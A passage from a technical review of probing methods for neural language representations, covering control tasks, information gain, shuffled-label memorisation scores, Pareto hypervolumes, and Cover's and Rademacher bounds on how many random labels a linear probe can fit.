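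The complaint about ambiguity is stronger, and earlier figures show how much it matters. In Zhang and Bowman's experiments on the Penn Treebank, giving each word its most frequent tag was right 89.9% of the time. On a control task, a lookup table could reach about 97%. A probe that only memorised words would therefore have a selectivity of about −7. Hewitt and Liang's multilayer probe has a selectivity of 4.5, which looks close to worthless if pure memorisation is assumed to score zero, but is more than 11 points above that of a lookup table. The control also misses some memorisation, because a list with one label per word doesn't test whether a probe can memorise combinations of neighbouring words. Zhang and Bowman suspected that probes on their untrained encoders were memorising such combinations.

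Selectivity penalises a representation for keeping words easy to recognise. It doesn't penalise what the network has learned about words, since no network has learned the control labels. A researcher who chose a probe by selectivity alone might also reject one that handles irregular words well.

Pimentel and colleagues also reinterpret two of Hewitt and Liang's examples. In the first, a multilayer probe mistagged "Systems" in company names. They reply that the more complex probe was more accurate overall and so misread the representation less often, but the difference in accuracy was a tenth of a point, which is weak support. In the second, a multilayer probe showed no advantage for ELMo's second layer over a baseline. They argue that a still better probe was needed, and that the linear probe's different result shows only that the information was more accessible. Many researchers want to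 measure accessibility, so the two sides differ less here than they appear to.

### Changing the vectors instead of the labels

Pimentel and colleagues propose an alternative that keeps the true tags and takes information out of the representation. Their control function replaces each token's vector with a vector for its word type, which removes the context. The gain is the uncertainty about the tag that remains with the type vector, minus the uncertainty that remains with the original:

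$$\text{gain} = H(T\mid c(R)) - H(T\mid R).$$

They estimated it for multilingual BERT in 11 languages, training 50 probes for each estimate and keeping the one with the lowest validation loss. They used two kinds of type vector. FastText vectors come from a separate model trained on text, and similar words have similar vectors. The other kind assigns each word an arbitrary code, so the probe has to learn about every word from the tagged data alone. These are some of the gains for part-of-speech tags, in bits:

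| Language | Uncertainty about the tag, *H*(*T*) | Gain over fastText | Gain over arbitrary codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.61 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| Czech | 3.33 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Finnish | 3.17 | −0.06 | 0.54 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | −0.13 | 0.52 |

BERT beat fastText in only five of the 11 languages but beat arbitrary codes in all 11. In Finnish, BERT did slightly worse than fastText and much better than arbitrary codes, so the result depends on the control even though BERT's vectors and the tags are the same in both comparisons. For labels of grammatical relations between words, which depend more on context, BERT beat fastText in every language, by up to 0.55 bits (in English).

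The negative values are impossible in theory, because the type vector is a function of BERT's vector and can't contain more information. They arise because each estimate includes the probe's error, which in those languages was larger with BERT's vectors than with fastText's. Gain can therefore be misleadingly negative, just as selectivity can. Pimentel and colleagues also point out that with perfect probes, gain would measure how much a sentence reveals about a word's tag beyond what the word itself reveals, which is a property of the language and not specific to BERT.

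Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An Information Theoretic View on Selecting Linguistic Probes*, defend Hewitt and Liang's distinction between a rich representation and a probe that has learned the task. They argue that selectivity and information gain largely coincide as criteria for choosing a probe, and show that the two have the same error up to terms that don't affect the choice. The criteria also agreed closely in their experiments.

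The algebra is easiest to follow if selectivity is also a difference in log loss. With *C* for the control labels,

$$H_q(C\mid R) - H_q(T\mid R) = \big[H(C\mid R) - H(T\mid R)\big] + \big[\text{error on control} - \text{error on real task}\big].$$

The estimated gain splits in the same way, with *H*(*T* | *c*(*R*)) in place of *H*(*C* | *R*). The first bracket doesn't depend on the probe, so for a fixed representation, a probe scores well on both criteria if it has small errors on the real task and large errors on the control. The first bracket does change between representations, so the two criteria can rank layers or networks differently even when they select the same probe. The criteria also differ in practice, because Pimentel and colleagues tune the control probe to do as well as it can, whereas Hewitt and Liang look for settings that make it do badly.

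### When no types carry over

A control task needs word types that occur in both the training and the held-out data. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) used the same control design for tasks that meet this requirement and tasks that don't. They followed 12 properties through the training of two Pythia language models and report selectivity for each. The seven that meet the requirement are classification tasks, such as part of speech. The other five are regression tasks, in which the probe predicts how common a token is or how likely it is to follow the one or two tokens before it.

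For the regression tasks, no token or token sequence appears in both splits, and the researchers drew the random control targets separately for each split. As Wang and colleagues note, memorising the training targets therefore can't help the control probe on the test set. Selectivity on these tasks no longer subtracts any memorisation, so it measures something different from selectivity on the other group of tasks.

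The regression scores have a further problem. They use *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the mean and negative for anything worse. Suppose the control targets have variance σ², and the control probe's predictions have the same mean, variance *v* and no relation to the targets. The expected squared error is σ² + *v*, so

$$R^2_{\text{control}} \approx 1 - \frac{\sigma^2 + v}{\sigma^2} = -\frac{v}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \text{selectivity} \approx R^2_{\text{real}} + \frac{v}{\sigma^2}.$$

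Selectivity would then be higher than the real score. The best layer of the larger Pythia model predicted token frequency with an *R*² of 0.886. If the variance of the control predictions were a fifth of the variance of the targets, selectivity would be 1.086, above the highest possible *R*². Worse, overfitting makes the control probe's predictions vary more, which raises selectivity, so the measure rewards the capacity it is supposed to penalise. The problem is smaller with accuracy, because the control score stays near chance and selectivity is roughly the real accuracy minus a constant.

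This need not undermine Wang and colleagues' main use of selectivity, which is to find when during training a property becomes readable fastest. A control score that stays nearly constant hardly affects the timing. They also compare the directions that real and control probes rely on, which doesn't require a held-out score.

The researchers also ran a better check for one likely shortcut. A probe can partly predict how likely a token is after two others just from how common the token is, or how often it follows the token immediately before it. Assigning a random target to each three-token sequence can't expose this shortcut, because the shortcut relies on parts of the sequence. The better check has probes predict only what the earliest of the three tokens adds. In the larger model, the best *R*² fell from 0.764 for the full probability to 0.179 for that part.

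### Can the split replace the control?

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* studies letter counting and argues that control tasks don't apply to its setup because no word appears in both the training and test data. The paper adds that a token's identifier doesn't reveal its spelling, and that the linear probe it uses has minimal capacity.

The argument about the split holds for whole words, but it doesn't justify the paper's claim that memorisation is structurally impossible. Models break many words into smaller tokens, and different words can end in the same token. In the word-level experiment, the probe reads the model's state at the word's last token, so it could memorise how many times a letter occurs in a common ending and do better than chance on new words with that ending. The token-level experiment avoids this problem because no token appears in more than one split. The argument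 that relies on the probe being linear is weaker, because a linear probe reached 71.2% on Hewitt and Liang's control task.

A control could test for the remaining shortcut by assigning each token a random number and labelling each word with the sum of its tokens' numbers. These labels are unrelated to spelling, but a probe that memorises tokens can still predict them for new words. The same control would suit the token sequences in the Pythia experiments.

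The choice of type to hold out depends on what the probe might memorise. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, the scenarios built from templates fall into eight kinds, and scenarios of the same kind can share a background story. Splitting by individual scenario could put the same story in both the training and test sets, so the researchers trained on seven kinds and tested on the eighth, in rotation. They used random splits for scenarios based on real posts, which have no templates.

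### Matching the control to the shortcut

If a split can't remove a shortcut, the control labels should be random in every respect except the one that the shortcut uses, and that one must carry over to the held-out data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* did this with its one random label per position. Its other control, which shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, has a baseline that follows from the chance calculation. Let *z* be the feature that the shortcut uses, here the position. Within each value of *z*, predictions and shuffled labels are independent, so

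$$\mathbb{E}[\text{accuracy}] = \sum_z P(z)\sum_k q_{k\mid z}\,p_{k\mid z} \;\le\; \sum_z P(z)\,\max_k p_{k\mid z}.$$

*P*(*z*) is the share of held-out examples with value *z*, and the other two terms are the earlier shares calculated among those examples. The upper limit is the accuracy of always guessing the most common label for each *z*.

This shuffle would address the objection about ambiguity if it were applied to tagging with the word type as *z*. If "run" is a verb in 60% of its occurrences and a noun in 40%, the shuffle keeps those proportions, but the tags no longer depend on the rest of the sentence. A lookup table would be about equally accurate on the real and the shuffled tags, so its selectivity would be close to zero instead of −7.

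But the shuffled tags are no longer arbitrary. Most words would keep their usual tag, which a probe could predict from what the network has learned about nouns and verbs, without memorising anything. The score would show how much the probe gains from context, which the gain over a type-level control also estimates. It would not measure the probe's capacity to memorise, because that requires labels that the network can't help the probe predict.

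## Measuring capacity by how well a probe memorises shuffled training labels

A more direct way to measure a classifier's capacity is to train it on random labels and count how many of those labels it gets right. The method comes from research into why large networks generalise. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels in standard image datasets with random ones and trained ordinary image networks on them, with the same settings they had used for the true labels.

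One of their datasets, CIFAR10, has 50,000 training images in ten classes, so guessing is right 10% of the time. These are the results without weight decay or other explicit regularisation:

| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 100.0% | 9.8% | 85.8% |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | 99.8% | 9.9% | 76.1% |
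| Multilayer perceptron, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100.0% | 10.5% | 52.4% |
| Multilayer perceptron, one hidden layer | 1.21 million | 99.3% | 10.6% | 50.5% |

The networks memorised almost every random label, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels, but its test accuracy was 0.11%, about the same as guessing.

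Zhang and colleagues wanted to measure what they call a model's effective capacity, which depends on how the network is trained as well as on its architecture. On ImageNet, weight decay lowered training accuracy on random labels from 95.2% to 87.8%. On CIFAR10, AlexNet fitted nearly all the random labels without weight decay but failed to converge with it.

All four networks in the table memorised over 99% of the labels, so the score can't rank them. It separates classifiers only when some of them can't memorise all the labels. Even then, a classifier's capacity isn't a fixed number of labels. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018) used shuffled labels on images of handwritten digits and found that networks needed fewer trainable parameters per label as the training set grew. This may be because they reuse some of the same machinery to memorise different examples.

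### Shuffling a probe's training labels

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues applied the test to probes in *Pareto Probing*. They measure memorisation as a probe's training accuracy after shuffling the labels across individual tokens.

Shuffling doesn't change how many tokens have each label. A probe that memorises nothing can still give every token the most common label, so the lowest accuracy to expect is that label's share of the tokens, about 13% with Penn Treebank tags.

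The shuffle has to happen once, before training starts. If the code reshuffles the labels on every pass through the data, the probe has no fixed labels to memorise. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, reshuffled on every pass as a check, and accuracy on the random labels stayed at about chance.

The score requires one extra training run per probe, which some researchers already do for another reason. For example, the shuffled-label control in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* includes such a run for every concept and data split. Scoring those probes on their shuffled training labels would have given memorisation scores with almost no extra computation.

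### Recognising words and telling occurrences apart

The memorisation score differs from the control task of Hewitt and Liang in both the labels and the tokens used for scoring. Crossing these two choices gives four possible measurements:

| Random labels | Scored on training tokens | Scored on held-out tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One per word type | How well the probe can fit an arbitrary word list. Recognising words is enough for 100%. | How well it can apply that list in new sentences. This is control-task accuracy. |
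| Shuffled over tokens | How many unrelated labels the probe can store. This is the memorisation score. | Nothing about capacity, because the expected accuracy is chance. |

If control-task accuracy is low, the probe may have failed to fit the word list, or it may have fitted the list but failed to recognise the words in new sentences. Accuracy on the control task's training tokens distinguishes the two cases, and measuring it doesn't require training another probe.

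The control task and the memorisation score test different abilities. A lookup table with one entry per word would get 100% on a control task's training tokens and about 97% on held-out ones. It would do badly on shuffled tags, because the thousands of occurrences of "the" would have many different tags and the table could give them only one. At best, it would be right about the occurrences with the most common tag. To score well, a probe has to distinguish one occurrence of "the" from another, which it can do only if the representation gives each occurrence its own vector.

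FastText gives every occurrence of a word the same vector, so a tagging probe on fastText can't beat the lookup table, whatever its size. If $n_{v,k}$ is the number of training tokens of word *v* that receive shuffled label *k*, the highest possible memorisation score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{v}\max_k n_{v,k}.$$

With a contextual network such as BERT, where practically every token has a distinct vector, the limit is 100%.

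### Shuffling the words too

Pimentel and colleagues propose a second version, which they call fully shuffled. They shuffle the labels and also the words of the text before the network processes it. Word frequencies stay the same, but the sentences no longer have any syntax. The probe trains on the vectors of these scrambled sentences, and its score is again its accuracy on the training data.

The reason is that neural networks can exploit structure in their input to memorise labels, even random ones. A probe might store arbitrary labels more easily for real sentences because it can use syntactic patterns to tell the tokens apart. Comparing the two scores for the same probe is meant to show how much its capacity depends on such patterns. If the scores are about equal, the probe can memorise just as well without the patterns.

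Pimentel and colleagues found that probes could memorise much less from scrambled sentences in English dependency parsing, where the probe has to find each word's head. In tagging, scrambling hardly changed the results for BERT. The comparison works only for contextual networks, because a fastText vector is the same wherever the word appears.

Pimentel and colleagues interpret a difference between the scores as a bias of the probe towards real language. Part of the difference could also come from BERT, which learned from ordinary text and may produce less distinctive vectors for scrambled sentences. Disorder also doesn't always make memorising harder. Zhang and colleagues found that image networks started to fit random labels sooner when the images were random pixels too. They suggest that random images are further apart than natural images of the same category, which makes them easier to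 label arbitrarily.

### A linear layer that memorises ImageNet

Becker and colleagues use the same kind of score to study the network instead of the probe. They assigned each ImageNet training image one of 100,000 random labels and trained a single linear layer to predict it from the final features of a vision transformer. The transformer was trained only on the true classes. By the end of training, the linear layer predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly.

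That run trained the layer and the network side by side, so low early scores might have meant only that the layer needed more time. The researchers also froze the network after each epoch (one pass through the training data) and trained a fresh layer on its features, which is the usual way to train a probe. The fresh layer failed to fit the random labels when trained on an untrained network's features. In the trained network, accuracy was nearly 0% for a layer attached after the first transformer block and high for layers attached after the later blocks.

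Becker and colleagues conclude that the score reflects what the network retains about individual training images, while Pimentel and colleagues treat it as a measure of the probe. Both uses make sense as long as only the vectors or only the probe changes. Training different probes on the same vectors shows which probe can memorise more, and training the same probe on different vectors shows which vectors are easier to memorise from. If both change at once, the score alone doesn't show which caused the difference.

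The number of possible labels also affects the score. As Becker and colleagues increased it, accuracy first fell, because guesses were less often right, and then rose, because the linear layer, which has a separate set of weights for each label, grew larger. The task fixes the number of labels for a probe, so it is unsafe to compare memorisation scores between a task with 17 labels and one with 45.

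In an earlier version of this work, *Learned Random Label Predictions as a Neural Network Complexity Metric* (2024), Becker and Risse found that dropout, weight decay and label smoothing (training towards slightly softened labels) each reduced accuracy on random labels. Dropout did not reliably reduce accuracy on Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. The experiments differ too much to compare directly, but the contrast would make sense if dropout mainly discourages memorisation that helps only on the training examples.

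### What the score has in its favour

The memorisation score directly tests whether a probe can fit arbitrary labels. Control-task accuracy also depends on how well the probe recognises words in new contexts and how many of the held-out words appeared in the training set. A smaller training set therefore lowers the ceiling on control-task accuracy, but it would usually raise the memorisation score because the probe has fewer labels to memorise.

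*Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) proposes comparing a probe's accuracy on test words that occurred in its training data with its accuracy on similar words that didn't. This comparison uses the true labels, so it estimates how much a particular probe has memorised, whereas shuffled labels show how much a probe of that kind could memorise.

The memorisation score can also compare any two classifiers. Pimentel and colleagues also tried measuring complexity by the rank and the nuclear norm of a linear probe's weight matrix. The nuclear norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values and a smoother measure related to rank. Neither measure can compare a linear probe with one that has three hidden layers. They also had to add a penalty to the training objective to vary the nuclear norm, whereas the memorisation score only requires changing the labels.

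Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, also had to compare unlike probes, but they measured complexity as the number of bits needed to transmit a probe's parameters. Their subnetwork probe learns which of BERT's own weights to set to zero and puts a classification layer on top, without adding a hidden layer. Each choice to keep or remove a weight takes one bit. The number of bits for an ordinary weight depends on how precisely it is recorded, so they plotted the multilayer probe at both one bit and 32 bits per weight. The subnetwork probe was more accurate at every level of complexity, even when they assumed one bit per weight, which favours the multilayer probe.

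A probe that could only keep or remove whole weight matrices in BERT was accurate in tagging and parsing with as few as 72 bits, one for each matrix. That figure leaves out the classification layer, which has thousands of weights in tagging. A memorisation score would include whatever that layer can store, and wouldn't require deciding how many bits to count for each weight.

### The Pareto frontier and its area

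Pimentel and colleagues treat probing as a problem with two goals, high accuracy on the real task and low complexity. They plot each probe as a point, with its memorisation score as complexity on one axis and its accuracy on the other, rather than subtracting one from the other, as is done with control accuracy to compute selectivity. The two scores come from separate training runs with the same architecture and settings, one on the shuffled labels and one on the true labels.

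Suppose four probes trained on the same representation give these results:

| Probe | Memorisation score | Accuracy on the real task |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| D | 0.90 | 0.92 |

Probe C is pointless, because B is more accurate and less complex. The other three form the Pareto frontier, where any gain in accuracy requires a more complex probe. One representation Pareto-dominates another if its frontier is higher at every level of complexity.

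To compare whole frontiers with a single number, Pimentel and colleagues use the hypervolume, which in two dimensions is an area. *Efficient Pareto Manifold Learning with Low-Rank Structure* (2024) defines it as the size of the region between a set of solutions and a reference point. That paper, like others that maximise accuracy, puts the reference point at zero accuracy. For probes, the natural reference point is zero accuracy and a memorisation score of 1, the worst possible value on each axis. The hypervolume is then the area of

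$$\{(c,a) : 0<a,\; c<1,\ \text{and some probe has complexity below } c \text{ and accuracy above } a\}.$$

In the example, the best accuracy available is 0.80 for complexities from 0.30 to 0.50, 0.90 for complexities from 0.50 to 0.90, and 0.92 for complexities from 0.90 to 1.00. The area is 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.92 = 0.612.

*Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) notes that a frontier that dominates another always has the larger hypervolume. The reverse isn't always true, because two frontiers can cross. One representation may be better with simple probes and the other with complex ones, and comparing hypervolumes alone doesn't show this.

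The hypervolume also can't get close to 1 on most tasks. If the most common label covers 17% of the tokens, even a probe that memorises nothing has a complexity of about 0.17, so perfect accuracy at that complexity would give a hypervolume of only 0.83.

### Tagging and relation labels

Pimentel and colleagues ran the method on Basque, English, Finnish, Marathi and Turkish, using treebanks from Universal Dependencies. They compared multilingual BERT with three kinds of vector that ignore context: fastText, a fixed random vector for each word, and "one-hot" vectors, which start as arbitrary word codes and which they trained together with the probe. For English they added ALBERT and RoBERTa, two relatives of BERT.

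For each combination of language, representation and task, they trained 50 probes with randomly chosen settings. The probes had between zero and five hidden layers, 32 to 1,024 units per layer, and a dropout rate of up to 0.5. A probe with no hidden layers is linear. They trained every architecture on the true labels and again on the shuffled ones.

In tagging, the frontiers were nearly flat, meaning that probes that could memorise little were about as accurate as those that could memorise a lot. The differences between representations were also small. In English, BERT had a hypervolume of 0.79, fastText 0.75, and one-hot and random vectors both 0.70. In Marathi and Turkish, fastText scored higher than BERT.

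The other simple task was to name the grammatical relation, such as subject or object, between a word and its head, given the vectors of both. A dictionary compiled from the training labels gets 68% of these relations right in English, compared with 86% of part-of-speech tags. BERT's advantage was larger on this task, 0.80 against 0.69 in English, but no more than 0.04 in the other four languages.

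The choice of complexity measure changes some of these comparisons. With the nuclear norm, Pimentel and colleagues report that fastText and one-hot vectors Pareto-dominate BERT on tagging in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. This can only be true of the two combined, taking whichever is better at each level of complexity. One-hot vectors alone can't dominate BERT, because their hypervolume was slightly smaller in all three languages (0.84 against 0.85 in Basque). With memorisation scores, their hypervolume was much smaller than BERT's (0.57 against 0.71 in Basque). A likely reason is that training the vectors along with the probe lets even a small probe memorise many labels, and the nuclear norm of the probe's weight matrix doesn't measure this extra capacity.

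Pimentel and colleagues conclude that tagging and relation labelling are too easy to reveal how much syntax contextual networks encode. The word alone is usually enough to predict the label, so vectors without any context do nearly as well as BERT's.

### Dependency parsing

They therefore moved to full dependency parsing. They removed the LSTM from a standard parser so that the parser couldn't model context itself. This left two multilayer networks, one to process each word as a possible head and one to process it as a dependent, and a learned matrix to score each pair. Accuracy is the share of words for which the parser picks the right head.

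The memorisation score uses heads shuffled within each sentence. This leaves slightly more pattern than shuffling tags does. A verb with four dependents still has four after the shuffle, though different ones, so a probe can beat a uniform guess by favouring words that tend to have many dependents.

These are the hypervolumes, with tagging for comparison:

| Language | Tagging: BERT | Tagging: fastText | Parsing: BERT | Parsing: fastText | Parsing: random | Parsing: one-hot |
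|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Finnish | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Basque | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Turkish | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Marathi | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

BERT's lead over fastText in English grew from 0.04 in tagging to 0.17 in parsing. In Finnish, where the two had tied on tagging, BERT led by 0.13 in parsing. ALBERT matched BERT in English at 0.57, and RoBERTa reached 0.54. Along the frontiers, more complex probes parsed more accurately, as expected, and linear probes no longer matched multilayer ones.

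Marathi is the exception, with fastText slightly ahead of BERT and random vectors close behind. Its treebank has only a few hundred sentences, so a probe has little data to learn parsing from and can easily memorise it, both of which would reduce the hypervolume. Because treebank size can affect the hypervolume, it makes more sense to compare representations within a row than languages within a column. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 probably mean little even within a row, since each number comes from one random sample of 50 probes.

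Pimentel and colleagues take the parsing results as evidence that contextual networks encode much more usable syntax than vectors without context. But the comparison favours BERT in one respect, because fastText vectors contain no information about a word's position in the sentence, and without its LSTM the parser had no other source for it. Given a sentence with two nouns and an adjective, a parser using fastText can't determine which noun the adjective is next to. Some of BERT's lead may therefore come from word order alone, which an untrained network could also provide.

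Results from Cao and colleagues suggest that training matters too. They ran a multilayer probe on an English BERT and on a copy that kept its word embeddings but had the rest of its weights reset at random. The trained network was only slightly ahead in tagging, at 90.3% against 86.5%, but far ahead in parsing, at 76.7% against 54.1%, where they also required the right relation label.

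## How many random labels a linear probe can fit

For two equally likely labels, a researcher can predict a linear probe's memorisation score before training it, mainly from the number of training examples, *n*, and the number of coordinates in each representation, *d*. The researcher can then check the measured score against this prediction. The prediction also shows how much a "simple" linear probe can memorise when *d* is large.

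### Counting the labellings

A set of *n* points has 2ⁿ possible labellings with two classes. A linear probe without a constant term separates the classes with a hyperplane through the origin. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gives the number of labellings that some such hyperplane separates without error:

$$S(n,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{k}.$$

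The formula requires the points to be in general position, meaning that any *d* of the vectors (or all of them, if there are fewer than *d*) are linearly independent. The formula is named after Cover because of a 1965 paper, though Cover credits several earlier authors and traces their proof to the mathematician Schläfli.

Cover's own proof adds the points one at a time. Take a separable labelling of *n* points and add another point. The new point can always receive at least one of the two labels. It can receive either if some separating hyperplane passes through it, because a slight tilt then puts it on whichever side is needed. Such a hyperplane exists exactly when the labelling remains separable after projecting the old points onto the (*d* − 1)-dimensional space perpendicular to the new one. So

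$$S(n+1,d) = S(n,d) + S(n,d-1),$$

and applying this repeatedly gives the formula.

A constant term acts as an extra coordinate that equals 1 for every point, so *d* becomes *d* + 1. For four points in the plane, no three on a line, *n* = 4 and there are three coordinates, so the formula gives 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. Levin (2026), in *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space*, gives the same count for the corners of a square. The two exceptions are XOR, which puts diagonally opposite corners in the same class, and its complement. If one of the four points lies inside the triangle formed by the others, two different labellings fail, but the count is still 14. Levin's statement of the general theorem omits the extra coordinate. The formula would give only 8 here without it, though the difference hardly matters with thousands of coordinates.

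Dividing by 2ⁿ gives the chance that a random labelling is separable, which equals the chance of getting at most *d* − 1 heads in *n* − 1 tosses of a fair coin. This chance is 1 up to *n* = *d*, exactly one half at *n* = 2*d*, and almost zero far beyond 2*d*. When *d* is large, it falls abruptly around *n* = 2*d*. For vectors of 4,096 coordinates, a common size in language models, a linear probe can fit about 98% of all labellings of 8,000 examples, half the labellings of 8,192 and about 1% of the labellings of 8,400.

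Cover also considers adding randomly labelled points until the probe can no longer fit them all. The number it fits has a mean and median of 2*d*, or "two random patterns per adaptive weight". Restricting the weights lowers this limit. *Rademacher complexity and spin glasses* (Abbara, Aubin and colleagues, 2019) reports that physicists predict a limit of about 0.83 patterns per weight when every weight is +1 or −1. For a network of *m* hidden units that decide by majority vote, the predicted limit grows in proportion to *m*√(log *m*) patterns per input coordinate, slightly faster than the number of weights.

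### When the probe can't fit everything

Probing datasets often have far more than 2*d* examples. A linear probe then has almost no chance of fitting every random label, but it can still fit more than half of them. The fraction it fits is easiest to calculate for a probe trained by least squares, which minimises the squared difference between its scores and labels coded as +1 and −1.

Let *X* be the matrix with one representation per row, and let *y* be the vector of random labels. The fitted scores are

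$$\hat y = My, \qquad M = X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top .$$

The matrix *M* projects the labels *y* onto the *d*-dimensional space of score patterns that the probe can produce. Because *M* is a projection, *M*² = *M* and its diagonal entries sum to *d*. For random labels, the expected squared length of *My* equals that sum. The squared length of *y* is *n*, so the probe fits an expected share *p* = *d*/*n* of the labels' variance.

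To get from variance to accuracy, multiply each fitted score by its label. The prediction is correct if the product is positive:

$$y_i\hat y_i = M_{ii} + \sum_{j\neq i} M_{ij}\,y_i y_j .$$

The first term is the example's leverage, the influence of its own label on its own score. The rest is noise from the other labels, with mean zero and variance *M*ᵢᵢ(1 − *M*ᵢᵢ). The leverages add up to *d*, so if they are all equal, each is *p*. If the noise is also roughly normal,

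$$\text{training accuracy} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}\right),$$

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. A held-out example's label had no influence on the fit, so only the noise remains and accuracy is 50%.

These are the predictions for vectors of 4,096 coordinates:

| Training examples | Share of variance fitted | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy |
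|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.82 | 98% | 50% |
| 8,192 | 0.50 | 84% | 50% |
| 20,000 | 0.20 | 69% | 50% |
| 40,960 | 0.10 | 63% | 50% |
| 163,840 | 0.025 | 56% | 50% |

Once *n* is much larger than *d*, four times as much data roughly halves the margin over guessing.

The first two rows also show that least squares doesn't fit as many labels as a linear probe can. With 5,000 examples, a hyperplane that fits every label almost certainly exists, but least squares gets about 2% of the labels wrong because it minimises squared error instead of the number of mistakes. Logistic regression without regularisation would find such a hyperplane if training ran for long enough. Two linear probes can therefore have different memorisation scores on the same vectors only because their training procedures differ.

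The accuracy formula assumes that leverage is even and that scores are approximately normal. Uneven leverage lowers the predicted accuracy, because each increase in leverage adds less accuracy than the last. If half the examples had a leverage of 0.9 and half 0.1, the average would still be 0.5, but the predicted accuracy would fall from 84% to 81%. The normal approximation requires each score to depend on many other labels. It fails, for example, if the data consist of *d* linearly independent vectors that each occur twice. The probe then fits both copies when their labels agree and has to guess when they differ, so its accuracy is 75%, although the formula predicts 84% because every leverage is 0.5.

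The variance result holds without either assumption. Gerace, Krzakala and colleagues (2022), in *Gaussian Universality of Perceptrons with Random Labels*, prove that for data from any mixture of Gaussian clouds, the unregularised squared loss approaches ½(1 − *d*/*n*), half the share of variance left unfitted, as *n* and *d* grow. In their experiments, the loss on three image datasets, converted to features by fixed transformations, followed the same curve. The shape of the data doesn't matter because the projection argument uses only the rank of *X*.

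Gerace and colleagues found the same agreement for the hinge loss, which penalises scores on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The agreement is more surprising here because no simple projection explains it. Their proof for such losses assumes that all the clouds have the same covariance. They only conjecture that the result extends to the number of misclassified examples, which a memorisation score counts.

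With more than two labels, a probe can beat guessing by much more. For *K* equally common random labels, the same approximations give

$$\text{training accuracy} \approx \Pr\!\left[\sqrt{\frac{Kp}{1-p}} + z_1 > \max(z_2,\dots,z_K)\right],$$

where the *z*'s are independent standard normal variables. With 45 labels and *p* = 0.1, a least-squares probe would fit about half the training labels, compared with 2% by guessing. Each extra label brings another *d* weights, and the variance of the noise in each label's score falls as the labels become rarer. Real tags are not equally common, so the figure is only a rough guide to a tagging probe.

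### Rademacher complexity

Learning theory has a name for the best possible result on this test. Let σ₁, …, σₙ be independent random labels, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let *F* be a family of probes whose outputs are also +1 or −1. The empirical Rademacher complexity of the family on the representations *h*₁, …, *h*ₙ is

$$R = \mathbb{E}_\sigma\left[\max_{f\in F}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i f(h_i)\right].$$

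Every correct prediction adds 1/*n* to the sum and every mistake subtracts 1/*n*, so the sum equals twice the accuracy minus one. Therefore

$$\text{best expected training accuracy} = \frac{1+R}{2}.$$

A family that can fit every labelling has *R* = 1, and a single fixed probe has *R* = 0. Abbara and colleagues derive the same relation from the physics of disordered magnets, where the number of labels the best classifier gets wrong corresponds to the lowest possible energy. Gerace and colleagues print the relation with an extra factor of *n*/*d*, which is correct only when one counts errors per coordinate, as Abbara and colleagues do, rather than per example.

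Training doesn't always find the best probe, so a memorisation score *A* on random binary labels gives, on average, a lower bound of 2*A* − 1 on *R*. The bound can be loose. With 8,192 examples, the least-squares score of 84% gives a bound of 0.68, but *R* for linear probes is close to 1. Abbara and colleagues show that for random Gaussian data, *R* stays at 1 up to *n* = 2*d* and eventually falls in proportion to √(*d*/*n*).

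Becker and colleagues interpret random-label accuracy as an estimate of *R*, although their method allows any number of labels. They acknowledge that the definition of *R*, which uses products of +1 and −1, doesn't extend naturally beyond two classes. For part-of-speech tags, then, the memorisation score resembles Rademacher complexity but doesn't estimate it directly.

Theorists use *R* to limit how far test error can exceed training error. In the version that Becker and colleagues quote, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the family satisfies

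$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + R + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 40,960 examples of 4,096 coordinates each, the least-squares result implies that *R* is at least 0.26. At 95% confidence, the theorem therefore can't guarantee a gap smaller than 28 percentage points. The actual gap may be far smaller, because the guarantee has to hold whatever rule produced the labels. When Abbara and colleagues generated labels from a linear rule, the error of a linear classifier on new data was well below the Rademacher bound.

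### Limiting the weights

Suppose the probe's weight vector *w* can have a length of at most *B*, and the representations have a root-mean-square length of *L*. For the raw scores *w*·*h*, before taking the sign, *Chapter 9 Norm-constrained Hypothesis Class* gives the bound

$$R \le \frac{BL}{\sqrt n}.$$

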